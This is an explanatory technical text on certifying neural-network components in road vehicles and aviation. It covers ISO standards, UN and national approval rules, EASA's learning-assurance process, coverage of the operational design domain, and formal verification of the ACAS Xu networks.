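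Developers can divide an ASIL between independent elements. For example, they might add a simple limiter that cuts any braking to a short pulse unless a radar confirms the obstacle. If the limiter meets ASIL C on its own and the network cannot interfere with it, the network can be rated QM for unwanted braking. The equivalent aviation rule, in ARP4754B, is stricter and requires at least level C for the second item when the failure condition is catastrophic.

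The limiter does not address the opposite failure, in which the car does not brake for a real obstacle. For this failure, the same network can need a much higher level of assurance in a car without a driver. With an attentive driver, an analyst might choose S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. Without a driver, nobody is there to press the brake pedal, so C3 is hard to avoid and the result is ASIL D.

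### ISO 21448: when nothing is broken

ISO 21448 deals with the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. It covers harm that occurs when a *triggering condition* in the outside world exposes a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in the function as designed. In the bridge example, the insufficiency is the network's inability to reliably distinguish dark shadows from vehicles, and the triggering condition is low sun behind a bridge.

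The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown to the developers** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Development is meant to shrink areas 2 and 3. For area 2, engineers analyse weak points in the sensors and algorithms, test the identified scenarios, and change the design. They could train the network on more images of bridges, require radar confirmation before the car brakes hard, or exclude some conditions from the operational design domain (ODD). If the change works, the scenario moves to area 1.

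Engineers have to search for the hazards in area 3, because nobody can list them in advance. They drive on public roads, vary simulated scenarios at random, and study reports from cars already in service. When they find a hazard, it moves to area 2, where they can work on it. They can never show that area 3 is empty, so they set a criterion for acceptable risk in advance, such as a maximum rate of false braking. They also set in advance a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving, that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion. For rare accidents, the number of hours can be impractically large.

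This approach is harder to follow with a network than with hand-written logic. Retraining the network to handle bridge shadows can make area 1 scenarios hazardous again, so the team has to repeat old tests as well as run the new ones.

Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks could reduce area 3 more directly, because they also cover situations nobody has thought of. But they need a precise range of inputs, which camera images lack, so developers of camera systems rely mostly on the search.

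### ISO/PAS 8800: the learned component

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448 to address their functional insufficiencies. Its scope is broader than that of ISO 21448, which covers only functions that have to interpret the car's surroundings. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 also covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard and with less agreement among its members.

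The specification's lifecycle begins with the AI system's safety requirements, which come from the vehicle-level analysis. Developers refine these requirements, choose a design, specify and check the datasets, train the model, verify it, and analyse the remaining errors. After release, they collect data from the field, reassess the risk and retrain the model if necessary. At any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. The specification also describes *safety-related properties* that developers can use in a safety argument. They come from a broader set of AI properties, including robustness, reliability and predictability, in ISO's vocabulary standard for AI.

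However, the specification does not set levels of these properties that would make a system safe. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that AI is used too widely and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would achieve "an acceptably low level of residual risk", so it asks each project to build its own assurance argument. A company could therefore follow the whole document and still have an unsafe network. Whether the network is safe enough depends on the project's argument and on whether the reviewers are competent to find its weaknesses.

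### From missed stop signs to a limit on fog

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, shows what such an argument contains for a network that finds road signs in camera images.

Analysts start with the vehicle as a whole and decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. From the number of signs it is likely to pass, they calculate the highest acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records many frames of each sign, and the car needs enough distance to stop comfortably even when its brakes perform badly. From these facts the analysts derive the requirement that the network detect stop signs in the right place in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path. Two more requirements limit false detections, which could cause a rear-end collision,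 and errors of more than 1.2 metres in a sign's position.

A network can meet the 95% figure and still miss some signs entirely. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under 6 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 170 pictures. If the network misses one frame in twenty at random, it will still detect every sign many times. But if it never recognises one sign in twenty, perhaps because those signs are dirty or partly hidden, the car may drive straight past them. Hawkins expects the system's architect to specify how many detections the car needs for each sign. That number has to be a separate requirement, because an average over frames does not guarantee it.

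The engineers next translate the requirements into a measure they can use in training. Hawkins uses *mean average precision*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and how closely the network's boxes fit the signs. The network must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. The team must also justify 0.90 as sufficient for the three original requirements, since a good result on one part of the score can hide a poor result on another.

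The data must match these conditions. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in the UK, so the team removes signs not used in the UK. It also merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and generates artificial images because too few show heavy rain. One requirement is to have samples of every viable combination of conditions. The stated conditions give 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 when each is paired with all 43 classes of sign in the original data. That total is larger than the number of images, although some combinations cannot occur. A real team would need far more data or an argument for leaving some combinations out.

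The team then trains many candidate networks, starting from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck. It discards those that fail the requirements and picks the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. People who took no part in development compile a separate verification dataset, with extra images of difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. In one test, they add artificial haze until the network fails. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

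The vehicle's designers receive that result and first need to find out what visibility in metres corresponds to a haze level of 0.5, because the scale measures a change to an image, not the weather. If the ODD includes thicker fog, they can improve the network, add another sensor or stop the car from driving itself in such fog. The requirements, datasets, choice of model and test results all become evidence in the assurance argument. The example doesn't show how to convert an ASIL into a required score, so the project team has to justify its own conversion.

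### What became of Part 2

ISO had planned a second part with general requirements, also as a publicly available specification, but abandoned the proposal on 16 March 2026 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, 2026).

The work has continued as two projects for full International Standards, which ISO registered on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements and a lifecycle for any kind of AI. Further parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. Work on supporting reports about use cases and about methods and metrics began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

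ISO lists the 2024 specification as due for revision, but it remains the published document. Companies designing cars now will probably have to rely on it, because the new projects have only just started and International Standards usually take years to write.

### Who approves a car

None of these ISO documents is a law. A regulator may expect a carmaker to use them, but permission to sell a car comes from a separate process, which differs between Europe and the United States.

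In Europe, a manufacturer needs *type approval* before it can sell a new model. The manufacturer gives documents and sample vehicles to a national approval authority, such as Germany's KBA, and a technical service carries out or witnesses the tests. The manufacturer must then build every car to match the approved type. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals under it.

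In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal agency has to approve the vehicle before it goes on sale. After vehicles go on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests cars, investigates defects and can order a recall.

A European authority can reject the maker's evidence for a learned controller before anyone uses the system. In the United States, the maker may have just as much evidence, but federal law does not require the maker to show it to anyone before release. Some states, including California, do require a permit to operate driverless cars.

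### The UN regulation on automated driving

Until recently, UN vehicle rules mostly consisted of physical tests with pass marks. Such tests work for braking distance but are much less suited to a system that must handle any traffic it meets. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within a stated ODD. According to a co-chair of the group that drafted them, as reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on strict tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service.

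The UN rules on automated driving take two legal forms with a shared technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 is binding on the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and an approval in one is valid in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to write it into national law. Both cover systems from SAE Level 3, where a person must take over when prompted, to fully driverless vehicles, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

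A maker must satisfy the authority in several ways:

- *Safety management.* Auditors check that the company has working processes for managing safety throughout the system's life.
- *Safety case.* The maker presents its claims about safety, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. The approval authority reviews the case.
- *Testing.* The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker must also show that its simulations are credible.
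- *Monitoring in service.* The maker tracks how the system performs after release and reports significant safety events. The vehicle has to record safety-relevant data.

Monitoring can reveal problems before they cause many crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on possible warning signs to the UN drafting group (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The research used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. A rise in close following could therefore be a useful warning of a problem with a network, although it would not show the cause.

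Overall, the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but the rules don't define this standard numerically. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a UK proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver, for instance by checking whether a careful driver with a stated reaction time would have avoided a crash. Or they could define the behaviour expected in each situation and show that the system follows it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, later draft guidance doesn't favour either method by default. Two manufacturers could therefore gain approval using different definitions of a careful driver.

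The binding regulation, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after adoption. Until the regulation takes effect, the EU can use its own 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

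The UK has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. It has also examined whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the car. Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments, but the supplier might withhold information from the car maker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. A verification claim about the system would also need assumptions about the brakes and sensors of every car that might use it.

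Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that an approved system cannot rely on learning that changes it while it operates. The rules otherwise leave the choice of technology open, and allow an *end-to-end* system, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. In October 2026, Japan asked the drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, out of concern that investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies manage data, training and model updates, instead of writing technical tests for each type of AI.

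### The UK and US positions

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard as the UN. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A company remains responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives after it passes its tests. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

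The UK applies UN vehicle regulations, so manufacturers will be able to use evidence prepared for Regulation 185 in the UK. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help automated vehicles reach UK roads. Type approval and UK authorisation are still separate decisions.

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation to help form the government's position and consider how the regulation might relate to future US rules. In July, the agency began updating its voluntary guidance, and its proposed topics include safety cases and safety management. Comments on the guidance are open until 31 July 2027, so a binding rule does not seem close.

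NHTSA has put much of its effort into removing obstacles in the existing standards, many of which assume that a car has a human driver and conventional controls. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 standards apply to new designs, particularly automated ones. A company whose vehicle cannot meet a standard can apply for an exemption, and AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) lists a temporary one for Zoox, which makes a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Changing a standard about pedals makes the car legal to sell but gives no evidence about whether the network drives well.

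### How aviation and road vehicles compare

| | Aviation | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A probability per flight hour for each failure condition | Hardware failure rates set by ASIL; for automated driving, a careful human driver |
| Evidence | Objectives in standards that the regulator has accepted in advance | ISO standards, usually by choice; a safety case and monitoring under the UN rules |
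| Assessor | The regulator, or people to whom it delegates the work | An approval authority in Europe; no outside federal approval in the US |
| Learned parts | Draft standard limited to level C and offline supervised learning | No cap on ASIL or training method; no learning in service under the UN rules |

The aviation and road targets measure different things, although the aviation target looks far stricter. US roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 30 mph. The comparable aviation limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together, not the 10⁻⁹ for a single failure condition. That limit is only about four times lower than the road figure, though one airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

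Fleet size matters too. If ten million cars each drive 400 hours a year, a hardware fault that violates a safety goal at 10⁻⁸ per hour will occur about 40 times a year. Most of these faults may injure nobody, but a fault that is rare in any one car can still occur somewhere in the fleet every week or two. A design error in a network is worse in this respect because every car with the same software has it.

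The independence of the assessor varies within each industry as well as between them. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires a functional safety assessor from outside the department that developed the product, but the assessor can work for the same company. The FAA also lets approved staff at manufacturers make some findings on its behalf, but it remains responsible for the certificate, whereas an American car maker certifies its own vehicles. An outside assessor is especially valuable for a learned component because the standards leave so much to the developer's safety argument, and the people who wrote that argument will find it hard to notice what it leaves out.

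Aviation responds to uncertainty about learned components by capping them at level C, while the road rules allow them in any function if the maker can justify them convincingly. A network as critical as those for ACAS Xu could in principle meet an ASIL D requirement in a car. The road approach is more flexible, but approval depends heavily on how well the authority can judge a neural network, and authorities have little experience of doing so.

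Joyce and colleagues recommend that aerospace companies use ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim solution, since little of its content is specific to cars. It could help them organise their evidence for a network above level C, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

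## Writing a specification and data requirements that can be checked

An assurance level or ASIL determines how much evidence a controller needs, but the evidence must support a precise claim. Nobody can test or prove "avoid other aircraft" until someone writes down which situations it covers and which outputs would violate it. For a learned controller, the training data is also part of the specification, so developers need requirements for the data as well as the outputs.

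### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw product development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the finished parts and back up through tests at each level. In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA extends this to a W, because developers verify a network once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The V still applies to everything around the network.

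| Step | What the applicant does | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives safety, functional, security and interface requirements for the learned constituent from those of the system | Numbered requirements and a record of their review |
| ODD | Lists the operating parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other | An ODD description that experts have reviewed |
| Data quality requirements | Sets the necessary accuracy, origin, labelling quality, completeness and independence | Requirements for every data set |
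| Data management | Collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides them into training, validation and test sets | Stored data sets, with a reproducible record of each operation |
| Learning | Sets the loss, the measures of performance and their acceptable levels, then trains | Training curves and results on the validation set |
| Verification of the trained model | Runs the test set and checks requirements, stability and robustness | Test results, which go to the safety assessment |
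| Implementation | Converts the model into software or hardware for the aircraft | A list of the conversions and the differences they may cause |
| Verification of the deployed model | Repeats the tests on the aircraft's computer and with its sensors | Results compared with those of the trained model |

Developers use the *validation set* during training to compare candidate models. This is unrelated to validation in the sense of checking that the requirements are right. They keep the test set back until they have chosen a model. If that model fails the test, they correct the data or the training settings and train again. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, because the team has used it to make a design decision, and that they may need a new one.

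Training can also produce requirements that nobody foresaw, such as a minimum image brightness. EASA calls these *derived requirements* and wants them sent back to the safety assessment, since the people who graded the failure conditions did not know about them.

Finally, the applicant checks the verification itself by confirming that the test set covers the whole ODD, that every requirement has a test or analysis, and that the performance tests cover all pairs of ODD parameters. This check serves the same purpose as structural coverage in DO-178C, but it is used to find gaps in the operating conditions instead of the code, which makes more sense for a network.

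The agency describes the evidence but mostly leaves open how to produce it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes one set of procedures for the early steps. These procedures derive the ODD from a description of how the system will operate and a breakdown of its functions. Proposed Issue 3 renumbers EASA's objectives, but Christensen and colleagues matched the ones they rely on to the new numbers and found that their argument still held.

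### Comparison with a complete reference

The easiest specification to check is one that gives the right answer for every input. Christensen and colleagues have one for HCAS and VCAS, because both come with lookup tables. They require the system to give the table's advisory at every point on the table's grid. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, and VCAS has nine networks with 4,053,465 points each, so a computer can check all of the roughly 39 million points. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. The team stored the correct advisories for the mismatched points, roughly 7,500 for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS, in a separate table.

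Christensen and colleagues trained and tested on the same points, although EASA wants a test set with no points in common with the training data. They argue that this requirement protects against poor behaviour on unseen inputs, and that a finite grid they have checked completely contains no unseen inputs. That seems right for the grid, but real aircraft fly between the grid points. Christensen and colleagues round each situation to the nearest point, whereas they describe the original table-based versions as interpolating the scores between points. The same table can give different advisories under the two methods, so the specification has to state which one is used. Neighbouring bearings in the HCAS table are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the apparent position of an intruder 50,000 feet away by almost 4,000 feet.

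Christensen and colleagues describe earlier research that avoided this gap by dividing a slice of the ACAS Xu table into 304,000 boxes. Proof tools checked whether every advisory the network could give inside each box was consistent with the table. Consistency throughout a box covers the space between the points, but it is much harder to establish than agreement at the points alone.

Even perfect agreement reproduces the table's mistakes, so someone still has to validate the table.

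### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Without a complete reference, engineers can still write down particular outputs that would be wrong. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties for the early ACAS Xu networks:

| No. | Networks | Situation | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit |
| 2 | 36 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score |
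| 3 | 42 | Intruder close ahead, flying towards the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" |
| 4 | 42 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" |
| 5 | 1 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" |
| 6 | 1 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear of conflict" |
| 7 | 1 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn |
| 8 | 1 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" |
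| 9 | 1 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" |
| 10 | 1 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" |

A proof tool needs numbers in place of words like "far away". Let ρ be the distance to the intruder in feet, θ its bearing and ψ its relative heading in radians, and v_own and v_int the two speeds in feet per second. Property 1 is then:

If ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500.

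Property 3 is:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then at least one other advisory has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

These networks advise the action with the lowest score, so property 3 requires the network to advise a turn but allows a turn in the wrong direction.

The numbers also make property 3 much narrower than its description in words. Two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in under a second, and a turn at 3 degrees per second would change an aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The heading condition covers only half of the nearly head-on cases, because it requires ψ ≥ 3.10 and so excludes an intruder with a relative heading of −3.12, which is also almost exactly head-on. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' five-dimensional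 input range, compared with about one part in 5,000 for property 1.

A proof of property 3, which the next section covers, therefore rules out one specific error in one small region. That is still valuable, because no number of tests could rule out that error. But ten such properties do not come close to fully specifying collision avoidance, and a reviewer should read the inequalities before accepting a summary such as "the network always reacts to an intruder ahead".

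### When there are only labelled examples

Engineers cannot write even the first half of such a property for a network that finds pedestrians or runways in camera images, because the inputs are pixel values and no known inequality on pixels separates images that contain a pedestrian from those that do not. EASA similarly notes that it is impossible to codify every background that could appear in an image.

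Hawkins deals with this by defining the inputs in two ways. The *semantic* input space describes the world in terms such as road type, weather and kinds of sign. The *syntactic* input space describes the data, including image size and resolution. Software can check the syntactic part automatically, and in his example a filter can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the network. Whether a stop sign is present is a semantic question, and the only basis for answering it is the label given by a person who looked at the image.

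Proofs about vision networks therefore use substitutes, most often *robustness* to small changes. Take an image x that a person has labelled "pedestrian". The network is robust at x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε:

If |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x′) = label(x).

This property is precise enough to prove, but proving it gives little assurance that the network will recognise pedestrians. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2. A pedestrian in a coat of brightness 30 stands in front of a wall of brightness 200. If the camera moves enough to shift the image sideways by one pixel, pixels along the edge of the coat change by 170, far more than the proof covers. The proof also assumes that the label is correct, so if the annotator labelled a pedestrian as a post, a network that robustly makes the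 same mistake satisfies the property. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only the inputs close to particular examples.

The specification for a vision network therefore consists mostly of its data and a pass mark, such as Hawkins's requirement that the network detect stop signs in 95% of frames. The strength of such a requirement depends on which conditions the data include.

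### Describing and covering the ODD

EASA distinguishes the whole system's operating conditions from the ODD of the learned constituent. The constituent's ODD is often narrower, for instance because the network does not perform well enough in heavy rain. It can also include parameters that matter only to the network, such as image blur from a vibrating camera. Occasionally a range is wider than the system needs because the extra data improve training.

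The data must be both complete and representative, and a data set can be one without the other. A million recordings of ordinary flights may represent normal traffic well but contain no fast head-on encounters. A set with one example of every combination of conditions is complete but gives rare conditions as much weight as common ones. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a procedure for checking representativeness that first fixes the target distributions and then measures how well the data match them. The procedure takes the ODD as given, so it cannot detect errors in the ODD.

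To check whether a dataset is complete, EASA suggests dividing each parameter into ranges and counting the data points in each combination of ranges. Dividing six of the quantities that describe an ACAS Xu encounter (distance, bearing, relative heading, the two speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation) into five ranges each gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

Pairwise coverage needs far fewer. The six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of ranges, which makes 375 in total. Every test covers 15 of them, one for each pair, so at least 25 tests are necessary. In this case 25 are also enough. Number the ranges of each parameter from 0 to 4, let i and j each run from 0 to 4, and use these ranges for the six parameters in each test:

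i, j, i+j, i+2j, i+3j, i+4j (subtracting 5 until the result is below 5).

Each of the 25 combinations of any two parameters then occurs in exactly one test. This greatly reduces the number of tests, but the 25 tests cover only 500 of the 2,500 combinations of three parameters, and 0.16% of the 15,625 combinations of all the parameters. For example, the closest distance (range 0) and a bearing of straight ahead (range 2) occur together in only one test. The formula gives that test a relative heading in range 2, which means that the intruder is flying roughly the same way as the ownship. The tests therefore never include a close intruder ahead that is flying towards the ownship.

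EASA asks for pairwise coverage only when the applicant evaluates performance. It asks for coverage of the whole ODD for the test data and for stability under small disturbances, but doesn't specify how finely to divide the ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to meet the stricter requirement with VerticalCAS, also called VCAS. They kept every combination of ranges unless they had a reason to exclude it.

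Their full division has 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the previous advisory as a single range and assuming that the intruder flies level reduces this to 192,000. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in height to meet in the time remaining. The ownship can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, only height differences up to 100 + 53τ feet matter, which is about 630 feet at 10 seconds. Finally, they remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 combinations.

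Stefani and colleagues checked the data from their own earlier projects against this list and found that the 1.97 million rows covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. The same rows covered 6,455 of the original 192,000 combinations, but the team had excluded more than two thirds of those 6,455 as irrelevant. The earlier projects had not aimed for coverage, but the result shows that a large data set can still miss most of the relevant combinations. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

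The team's claim that the exclusions lose nothing relevant to safety seems too strong. Excluding a situation because it is currently harmless assumes that the controller will not make it dangerous. Suppose an intruder is 200 feet above the ownship, which is slowly descending, with 30 seconds left. The method drops this case because the aircraft are moving apart, but if the network wrongly advises a climb, it could create the conflict it is supposed to prevent.

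Stefani and colleagues acknowledge a more general limit, which is that a combination counts as covered once it contains one data point, even if the network's output there was wrong. Measuring coverage can therefore identify untested regions, but other evidence is needed to show whether the network behaves correctly in the tested ones.

### How specifications and data go wrong

Coverage figures cannot reveal a parameter that nobody listed. Christensen and colleagues mention two kinds of ODD for the same collision-avoidance system. One contains the network's inputs, and the other adds weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They treat the two as equivalent for their purpose, which is reasonable when the network is required to match a table. A claim that the aircraft will avoid collisions also has to account for reaction time, because a correct advisory could be useless if the pilot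 responds too slowly. A missing parameter usually shows up as a group of in-service failures that fall within every listed range but share some unrecorded condition.

Operational records can help engineers find realistic limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) uses such records to derive the ODD as a mathematical function that determines whether a situation belongs to it. The function accounts for how the parameters depend on each other, and repeating the calculation under the same rules gives the same ODD. But the method can only use recorded data, and the paper acknowledges that it does not establish every required aspect of data quality.

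Information can also leak between the training and test data when the two sets share no items. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a team that assigns frames at random will put near-duplicates in both sets. If 80% of the frames go into training, 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour there, since the chance that both neighbours are in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This split satisfies the rule about common data points, but the test mostly measures how well the network has memorized its training data. A leak typically shows up as a test score almost as good as the training score, followed by a sharp drop on a new road or airport. Splitting the data by journey or location usually exposes the problem before release.

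Errors in labels are harder to notice because the same errors can appear in the test set. If annotators overlook 5% of pedestrians, mostly those partly hidden by parked cars, a network that learns to overlook the same people gets a perfect score, and a better network that finds them is penalized for false detections. EASA asks for special attention to labels for this reason, particularly when people make them by hand. Developers can have a separate group relabel a sample, or compare the labels with data from a different sensor. If the disagreements cluster in one kind of scene, the annotators are probably making the same mistake. Random errors are also a problem, because with 2% of the labels wrong, even a perfect network scores 98%, and the data cannot support a requirement of 99%.

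Requirements written after the results are the hardest failure to judge, because some revision is legitimate. When Katz and colleagues found that almost every network violated property 2, they had a reason to think the property was wrong. EASA also allows developers to restrict the ODD to conditions in which the network performs well enough. This is honest if the aircraft can recognise the excluded conditions in operation and will stay out of them, and if the team tests the revised claim on new data. A team that just moves the boundary to exclude the failed tests and counts the remaining ones as a pass is being dishonest.

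A pass mark just below the achieved score is a warning sign that the requirements may have been written to fit the results, as is an ODD with gaps where the network failed. EASA asks applicants to decide how they will choose and check their tests of representativeness before using them, so that they don't justify a choice afterwards. It also asks them to keep the data sets and the tools that transform them under version control. If the team also keeps its requirements under version control, a reviewer can compare the date of each pass mark with the date of the first test run.

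## Proving properties of the trained network

Once engineers have written a property as inequalities, a program can try to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, where f is the network, X is the set of inputs the property covers, and Y is the set of outputs it allows. For property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, X is the small region where the intruder is close ahead and flying towards the ownship. Y contains every combination of the five scores in which some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".

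Such a program, called a *verifier*, usually looks for a *counterexample*, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, the property is false. If it rules out every counterexample, it has proved the property. It may also stop without an answer because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse. A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a *complete* verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

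### Why ReLUs make proofs hard

Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that these are easy to handle with *linear programming*, a standard method for finding values that satisfy many linear equations and inequalities at once. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases. Its output is zero if its input is negative and equals the input if the input is positive. For a network with n ReLUs, a verifier that tries every combination of cases has up to 2ⁿ linear problems to solve. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination is infeasible.

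There is probably no shortcut that works for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete*, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Their proof shows how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. One ReLU then evaluates the clause:

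clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach that number would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. (Some extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

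This result concerns the worst case, and a network trained to avoid other aircraft may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle. It also suggests that while anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, there may be no comparably short check for a proof.

### An example by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Let s = x₁ + x₂, and let the output be

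y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Here s lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(s) also lies in [0, 2]. Since s − 1 lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(s − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The highest value of y is 2 − 0 = 2, and the lowest is 0 − 1 = −1. The range [−1, 2] is correct but too wide to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they were unrelated. For y to reach 2, s would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second, which is impossible.

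Splitting into cases solves the problem. The first ReLU needs no split because s is never negative. The second gives two cases:

- If s ≤ 1, the second term is 0, so y = s, which is at most 1.
- If s ≥ 1, then y = s − (s − 1) = 1.

In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

A well-chosen straight line gives the same result without splitting. For any slope a between 0 and 1, the line a·z never rises above ReLU(z). Replacing the second ReLU with this line can only make y look larger, so

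y ≤ s − a(s − 1) = (1 − a)s + a ≤ 2 − a,

where the last step uses s ≤ 2. With a = 0 the bound is 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With a = 1 it is 1, and any slope of at least 0.5 is enough to prove the property. To bound y from below, the verifier needs a line above the second ReLU instead. The line s/2 works over this range, and it gives y ≥ s − s/2 = s/2 ≥ 0. The two lines together show that y lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range.

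### How verifiers search

Reluplex is an exact method that extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of each ReLU's input. If the whole range is positive or negative, only one case remains and no split is necessary. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter ranges left only one case for each of the others.

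Reluplex's developers compared it with general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Of four general logic solvers, two solved two properties each and the other two solved none. Several of Reluplex's developers later built its successor, Marabou.

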